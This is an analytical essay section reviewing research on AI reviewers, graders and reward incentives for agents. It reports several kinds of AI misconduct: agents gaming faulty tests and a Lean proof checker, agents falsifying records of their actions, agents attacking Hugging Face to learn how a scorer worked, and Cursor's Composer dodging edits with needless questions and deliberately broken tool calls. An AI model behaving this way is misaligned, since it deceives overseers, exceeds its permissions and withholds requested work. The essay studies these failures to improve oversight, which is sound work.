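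The 13 cases in which the reviewer broke a working program resemble false rejections, because it replaced work it should have left alone. There may have been more unnecessary rewrites, since replacing one working program with another doesn't affect the scores. The loss is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046), and the direct comparison between the two mixed pairings is not significant. The experiment is better evidence that review can do harm than that one order of these two models is always best. At least one of the repairs was trivial, since the reviewer just removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading a solution.

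### Correct criticism that changes nothing

If the reviewer only gives a verdict and comments, it can't overwrite good work, but someone else has to act on what it finds. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often someone did on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. They compared two ways of organizing agents built on the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. In the pipeline, a planner breaks down the problem, an executor produces an answer, and a reviewer either passes it or sends it back. In the discussion, three agents comment on a shared answer, and all three have to approve it. In both designs, acceptance determined whether an answer was ready for a final check against the known solution, and no agent received a reward for it. If the answer failed the final check, the agents could try again a limited number of times.

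| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Warnings that pointed to a real error (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer changed (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct warnings after which the answer became right | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false warning | 92% | 71% |

The pipeline's reviewer was supposed to block answers it judged wrong. It was more often right when it reported an error, but the executor usually kept the wrong answer anyway. In one case, the pipeline submitted the old answer even though the reviewer had supplied a corrected one.

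Ignoring the reviewer also protected correct answers from false warnings. If each design produced 100 warnings and the rates in the table applied equally to all of them, the pipeline's 86 correct warnings would lead to about four repairs, and its 14 false ones would cause the executor to change about one correct answer. The discussion's 64 correct warnings would lead to about 18 repairs, but its 36 false ones would change about 10 correct answers. The discussion would have the larger net gain, about eight answers compared with three, although its warnings are much less reliable.

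Yang and colleagues then tried to increase the executor's uptake of the reviewer's criticism. Requiring the executor to acknowledge the criticism instead lowered uptake from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy the new instruction by mentioning the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the reviewer's guidance directly in the executor's working context raised the share of problems solved to 86.3%, slightly above that of the original pipeline. But uptake was only 22.7%, lower than in the original, so better uptake cannot explain the improvement.

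A smaller test with a different model is further evidence that uptake doesn't determine accuracy. On 835 of the problems, agents built on Google's Gemma 3 took up 9.2% of correct warnings in the pipeline and 74.2% in the discussion, yet the pipeline solved more problems (65.6% against 58.7%). The discussion's advantage with gpt-oss-120b may also be partly due to its generating about 54% more text than the pipeline. With both models, though, a reviewer's precision was a poor guide to how much its reviews improved the work.

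An executor in this experiment lost nothing by ignoring the reviewer. If its reward depended on the reviewer's acceptance, it would have more reason to act on criticism, correct or not. It would probably follow the reviewer more often, but it might also abandon more correct answers in response to false warnings.

### Automatic checks that reject every solution

An agent can also review work by writing a program that checks it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen et al., 2026) tests how well 19 models do this on 222 tasks, which involve calling software tools, changing the state of an application, or repairing code. The agent sees the instructions a worker would see and writes a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers run these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which include several valid solutions per task, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to fool the check. No worker takes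 part, and acceptance is only a label that the researchers compare with the correct one.

The checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The benchmark's main score adds these two rates and subtracts 100, which gives the index 1 − a − b as a percentage, except in cases where a check crashes or times out. When all the models ran in the same software, scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. All the scores are positive, so on average a worker would still gain from doing better work, though much less than with a perfect check.

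In the records of nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checks that failed every solution to a task, valid or not. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checks rejected every solution. A worker trained with GRPO on these checks would learn nothing from about a third of the tasks, because every attempt would get the same verdict. The theory of random errors in the verdict predicts slower learning on every task, so it describes this situation badly. A developer would do better to find and replace the checks that never accept anything than to adjust the reward for an average error rate.

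In one task, a customer-service agent had to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. Another agent wrote the check and listed the tools a worker could use, but left out a harmless query that the task permitted. All nine valid solutions used the query, and the check rejected them all. The agent that wrote the check had tested it with a solution that did not use the query, and even that test never returned a pass.

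Yin and colleagues examined 16 such faulty checks from GPT-6 Astra to see why the agents' own tests had missed the problem. In eight cases, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule happened to allow. In the other eight, it had submitted the check without seeing a complete correct solution pass. The researchers chose these cases because they had failed, so the even split does not show how common each mistake is. Both mistakes suggest testing a check on several different correct solutions before using it.

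Tests that use only attacks would miss the rejection of valid solutions, or even reward it. On tasks that involve the state of an application, checks by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 in the common software to 66.2 in Anthropic's Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 in the common software to 26.2 in OpenAI's Codex.

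The agents that wrote these checks gained nothing by rejecting good work, so the high false rejection rates aren't evidence of a motive to withhold acceptance. Such faults also occur in checks that agents didn't write. Before the test, the researchers excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks, most of them because of confirmed faults in the checks that came with existing benchmarks.

### Models that approve failed attempts

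Models that judge work by looking at it, without writing a program, tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models that can read text and images to judge whether agents had completed tasks on websites, on desktop computers and with a simulated robot. They compared these judgments with the results of the benchmarks' scripts, some of which they had corrected. The models approved too many failures, which the researchers call agreement bias. In the worst cases, the models detected only about half of the failed attempts.

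The bias appeared in more than 13 model families and with more than 28 wordings of the request. Extra reasoning and majority votes did not remove it. It was stronger when the agent was more capable than the model judging it, and when the judging model could only choose between success and failure. In one example, an agent had to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. The reviewing model approved a flawed attempt and produced an argument for its verdict.

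A lenient reviewer and a strict one can have the same index but accept very different mixes of work. For example, the lenient one might accept 90% of successes and 50% of failures, and the strict one 58% and 18%, close to the rates of a middling model in *VerifierBench*. Both have an index of 0.4, so a worker gains equally from improving under either. But if only 20 of 100 attempts succeed, the lenient reviewer accepts 18 successes and 40 failures, while the strict one accepts about 12 successes and 14 failures. The lenient reviewer is therefore more dangerous when accepted work goes straight into use, and the strict one when rejected work is lost.

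Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first receives only the task and the opening screen, and describes what a successful attempt should look like. It then judges the attempt against that description. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. They also gave agents the verdicts as feedback during the work, without changing the agents' weights. The share of tasks completed rose by 9 points on websites, 5 on desktop computers and 8 on a robot task. Better verdicts can therefore improve an agent's work without serving as a reward, if the agent uses them.

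The researchers suspect that the bias comes partly from earlier training on human ratings, which may teach models to confuse what is true with what satisfies a rater. If so, a reviewer may be lenient because its training rewarded acceptance, even though its current task doesn't. Testing models that are already trained can't establish this cause. Newer models may also be less lenient than those in the study, which dates from 2025.

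### A paper that never passed review

A reviewer may reject the same work repeatedly without either kind of error being the cause. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and told it to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The agent could send drafts to a reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished document and a conference review form. The instructions made acceptance a goal, but the agent received no reward for it.

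The AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the drafts seem to have been weak enough to deserve this. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the final versions on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave them 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject"). They were harsher than the AI reviewer, whose usual verdict was "weak reject", but raised many of the same objections, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments. They knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them. However, the scores were so low that this probably didn't change the outcome.

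Correct rejections don't prove that the reviewer could tell good papers from bad ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the reviewer's accuracy because both papers deserved rejection. To establish it, they would need to give the same reviewer some papers that experts considered good.

The work stopped improving because the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never abandoned a failing approach and started again. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.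 When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the reviewer again rejected the drafts and the agent had many of the same weaknesses.

The reviews led the research agents to change their papers, but not in the ways that mattered most. After one draft scored 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for, and a later test overturned the paper's main claim. The agent dropped the claim, which made the paper more honest but no more likely to pass. In the mathematics pipeline, the executor often left its answer unchanged after correct criticism.

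The researchers read the logs and found no sign that repeated rejection had led the agents to hide or misrepresent results to make their papers more convincing. This is encouraging, but there were only a handful of runs, and the agents gained nothing from a better score. The task also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they could not answer the question, so both had to submit papers that their own reviewer had rejected.

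### Cheating after an accepted example

Verifier gaming is much more common when the check rejects honest work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or tailoring code to them, and required an agent that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. An agent could comply by submitting correct code or reporting the fault, or cheat by submitting code designed to pass the faulty test.

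The system labeled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, and agents often saw these labels in a shared record of their teammates' work. The labels brought no points and did not change any model's weights. The check rejected every correct solution and accepted every successful cheat, so the index 1 − a − b was −1, the worst possible value for separating honest work from cheating. A worker trained on these labels would learn to cheat, and the experiments tested whether seeing the labels could have a similar effect without training.

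The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammates' record with only honest work | 4% |
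| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled rejected by the automatic check | More than half |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected in nearly every case by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Most of the models cheated much more often when the record contained an accepted cheat. With one such example, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

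When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any other agent's work, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and were not told this. The statement only described how the system assigned its labels, and did not offer a reward or permit cheating. Many agents nevertheless treated it as a better guide to what was expected of them than the explicit rule.

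### Why rejection protected so little

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. Agents may take the accepted label as permission, because it shows what the system allows. They may also learn how to cheat from the record, because it contains code that works. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still read the code.

The experiments support both explanations. Changing the label on an identical cheat had a clear effect, and agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. But in one experiment, removing the labels from the record only reduced the number of agents that cheated from 81 to 74 out of 84. In another, agents working alone cheated in 4 of 60 cases without an example and in 12 of 60 when they saw a working cheat with no author or label. Most of the copying in a team can therefore continue without an accepted label, although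 the label increases it.

The design of the task gives two further reasons why rejection was a weak deterrent to cheating. First, the automatic check also rejected correct code, so an agent that saw a rejected cheat had no reason to expect honest work to do better. When six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated despite having seen only honest code, while no agents with an empty record did. Second, agents could run the visible tests themselves and find that the cheat passed, however it was labeled. Rejection might deter cheating more in a system whose tests accept correct work.

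The AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 workers that then saw the record still cheated. A reviewer can therefore catch nearly every cheat without preventing the next one. Because the experiment had no comparison group of workers that saw no cheat, it is unclear how many of the 59 cheated because of what they had seen. In the other experiments, between zero and 44% of agents that had seen no cheat cheated, depending on the instructions and the record.

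A note admitting that the test was faulty reduced cheating more reliably, from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna. An honest agent's warning in the team chat was effective if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes an experiment in which the system removes rejected cheats from the shared record.

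The effect depended largely on what the agent could still see. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. The cheating rate was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A fresh context therefore removed most of the effect, as deleting memory did for the agents that had learned to approve each other's work.

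In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and no submission had a label. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread of cheating. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

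The evidence is less varied than the total of 20,111 agents suggests. About four fifths used GPT-5.6 Luna, an agent that took part in several rounds is counted once per round, and agents in a network influence one another. Every problem had the same kind of fault, a test that no correct program could pass. The experiments show that acceptance labels can change behaviour without any reward, but not how often agents cheat when honest work can pass.

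### A hundred agents proving theorems

In a Google DeepMind study, agents had a real chance to succeed honestly, and cheating began after they had solved about half of the problems. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and could exchange messages and read accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions required genuine proofs and forbade them to bypass the check.

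Acceptance was worth more here than in Vaid's experiments, though it was not a training reward. The first accepted proof of a problem closed it to all other agents, so an agent that cheated could win a problem that others were still trying to solve honestly.

The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one agent found a weakness in the check. The method spread through the library and private messages, and within about 27 minutes agents had used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. According to Kumari, about 9% of the agents cheated from the start, and another 5% joined them after first following the rules. About 24% objected, more than the 14% that cheated, and 62% never became aware of the cheating.

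The objectors checked suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed reports and proposed repairs to the check. Some stopped working in protest. None of this changed the outcome, because no agent could remove an accepted proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. Some agents that had started honestly began to treat the automatic check as the real rule once they saw that it accepted false proofs.

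This was a single simulation with one model, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the minority that cheated was able to take every remaining problem because the check's verdict was final. Vaid's results suggest that the timing of the objections also mattered, since warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat. Reversing the acceptance would probably have helped the honest agents, though in Vaid's experiment 68% of agents still copied a cheat after an audit had reversed its acceptance.

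## Observations of systems in use and of incidents

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their products, so evidence beyond experiments is patchy. It comes from a company that trained models on its users' reactions, a software firm whose reviewers couldn't keep up, and an incident in which agents misjudged how a test would score them.

### A model trained on whether users accept its suggestions

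Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept.

Jain illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

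0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gets the most reward if it makes a suggestion when p is above 1/4 and shows nothing when p is below that. These numbers are only an example. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code was correct.

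Withholding suggestions in this way is desirable because unwanted ones distract programmers, and even a perfect model can't always predict what someone is about to type. If the model shows nothing, the programmer keeps typing. A threshold of 1/4 makes sense if an accepted suggestion does three times as much good as a rejected one does harm.

The same reward would be less suitable for work that someone has requested. If a coding agent doesn't attempt to fix the double-charging bug, customers keep paying twice, but a reward of 0 for doing nothing doesn't account for that harm. Lowering the reward for doing nothing to −0.25 would make any attempt with a chance of acceptance worthwhile, but it would also encourage the agent to submit patches it expects to be wrong.

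### What changes when the reviewer is an AI agent

A user who accepts a suggestion is mainly showing that they wanted it, while an AI reviewer's verdict is supposed to establish whether the work is correct. With a reviewer that makes mistakes, a threshold for acceptance can become a very different threshold for correctness. Under Jain's example reward, a worker gains by submitting a patch when its chance of being correct is above

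(0.25 − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the false acceptance rate, b is the false rejection rate, and a + b is less than 1.

| Correct patches accepted | Faulty patches accepted | When the worker gains by submitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Above a 25% chance of being correct |
| 90% | 20% | Above a 7% chance |
| 50% | 5% | Above a 44% chance |
| 90% | 50% | Always |
| 10% | 0% | Never |

A reviewer that withholds acceptance can therefore cause a worker to stop submitting work. In the last row, the worker would lose by submitting even a patch it knew was correct. Once it stopped submitting, the system would stall and the reviewer would have nothing to judge. This is a prediction from the example reward, and Jain doesn't describe such a collapse in Tab.

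Users also have no reason to reject a suggestion that would help them, but an AI reviewer might have one if its developer rewards it for finding faults. And Tab has many users with different habits, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. With a single AI reviewer, the same trick is more likely to work again.

### A coding agent that learned to avoid edits

Cursor later used a similar method to train Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways Composer learned to avoid a bad score without doing better work.

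Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its score. Discarded examples couldn't directly reinforce broken calls, but training made ordinary failed attempts less likely without penalizing broken ones, which may be how broken calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with broken calls as negative examples.

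Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from its edits and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask them never reversed. In Jain's example, by contrast, the incentive to show nothing reverses once the chance of acceptance passes 1/4. Cursor noticed the problem with Composer through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply.

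This is direct evidence that a worker in a deployed system withheld work because of its reward. But it is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the reward formula or a controlled comparison. The reward came from users' behaviour rather than an AI reviewer, though the same incentive could arise with an AI reviewer because it only requires that bad work score worse than no work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get something done, but only if the reward reflects what those people want. An AI reviewer doesn't need the finished code, so it may be less likely than a user to object when a worker asks another question instead of writing the code.

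### When reviewers run out of time

Review can get worse even when nobody gains from a wrong verdict. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

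The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table combines this growth with the changes in review. The counts are approximate and based on the assumption that the review percentages and the growth figure start from the same period.

| | Share before | Share after | Count before | Count after |
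|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share that received comments fell by almost half. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review and quickly approved the extra work. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily unsupported acceptance, because a reviewer can read good code carefully and have nothing to add.

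The company's target could also have encouraged lenient reviews, since it counted merged pull requests and the reviewers were engineers themselves. He and colleagues checked whether engineers had inflated their numbers, such as by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found little sign of it. They did not test whether the target changed reviewers' verdicts. Giving some reviewers fewer pull requests while keeping the target the same could help separate the two explanations. If those reviewers went back to commenting on a larger share, lack of time would be the better explanation.

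A company that needs more review capacity can run more copies of an AI reviewer, but copies that gain from approving bad work would approve more of it.

The study also illustrates a risk of using merges as a reward. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, while the amount of human review fell sharply. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated. They found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure misses many defects. Nothing indicates that the company used merges to train its AI tools. If an AI developer did, the model would receive the same reward for work that had been checked less and less over time.

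### A check that did not exist

An agent may also respond to a reviewer that it expects but that does not exist. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents had to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a flag, a piece of data they submitted as proof of success. The test led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

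According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read the public paper and code for the test, which describe a second check on whether an agent used the intended weakness. They told other agents about this check on an unauthorised message board, and many came to believe that the flag alone would not be enough. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the second check, so the agents' further efforts brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

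Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached the same conclusion about the agents' mistake in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

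The agents expected the scorer to search the record of their actions for the first appearance of the flag, and to disqualify them if they had obtained it improperly. Some therefore warned newcomers not to look at the flag. At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% falsified some entries, all in small tests. The agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full record could have read that too.

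Agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway sometimes risked their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. The threat of rejection can't deter an agent that expects to be rejected whatever it does, because it has no score to lose.

In the inspection game, a worker that expects a check has a reason to do honest work. In this incident, many tasks seemed to have no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents' belief in a stricter check led them to look for ways to fool it, much as Vaid's agents often cheated when the tests rejected correct code. This is compatible with Gans and Holden's explanation that the sanction was too small.

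The incident is good evidence of attempted verifier gaming, but weaker evidence about what agents learn from acceptance-dependent rewards. The grader was a program with no reward of its own, and its verdicts were used to test the agents, not to train them. But OpenAI reports that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the agents more likely to use similar methods in the test. The percentages from Wijk and colleagues cover only the agents that used the message board, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

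The incident shows that developers can't predict how agents will behave just by measuring a grader's real error rates. The actual grader would have accepted the improperly obtained flags, so a developer who knew only this might have expected the agents to submit them and stop.

### Credit for stopping

OpenAI plans to use more graders that check how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders will reward agents for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. Gans and Holden recommend similar credit for stopping. OpenAI doesn't report any results from the plan.

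Composer's unnecessary questions show how such a reward could go wrong. Suppose an agent thinks a task has a 10% chance of being broken and that it could solve a sound version 40% of the time. If a solution earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on average. A reward of 0.5 for stopping on any task would encourage the agent to give up. If stopping earned 1 point only when the task was broken, it would earn 0.1 on average, so the agent would do better to try. If the task had a 90% chance of being broken, stopping would earn 0.9 on average and an attempt only 0.04, so the agent would do better to stop.

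This solution requires someone to establish which tasks are broken. Wijk and colleagues note that it isn't always easy to tell whether an ExploitGym task is possible, and a model's failure to solve a task doesn't prove that it's impossible. If a reviewer decided instead, the agent would have an incentive to make hard tasks look broken.

### Why a withholding reviewer could go unnoticed

None of these accounts describes a trained AI reviewer that rejected good work to increase its own reward. That is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because none tested for it. Cursor trained workers on the behaviour of human users, He and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the AI reviewers, and the grader in the Hugging Face incident could not increase its own reward by rejecting work.

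A company could have a reviewer that rejects correct work and not notice. Faulty work that a reviewer accepts may later cause a visible failure, but correct work that it rejects is usually sent back for revision or discarded. If the worker makes a needless change and the reviewer accepts the new version, the final product may look fine. The only signs might be extra computing time and a lower acceptance rate.

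A lower acceptance rate has other explanations. In the earlier example, 80% of patches are correct and the careful reviewer accepts 76% of all patches. If the reviewer began to reject 30% of correct patches instead of 10%, the acceptance rate would fall to 60%. It would also fall to 60% if the reviewer stayed the same and the share of correct patches dropped to 57%. A developer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which had happened.

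The records that could distinguish these cases are usually private. Outsiders would need the reviewer's reward, its verdicts at several stages of training, and a sample of rejected work that someone had checked independently. A rise in false rejections could also come from a decline in the reviewer's ability, so they would need a comparison in which only the reward changed. A company that found the problem might correct the reward and never publish the case. The public knows about the edits Composer avoided because Cursor chose to describe them, and Wijk and colleagues could study the agents' beliefs about the scorer because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.
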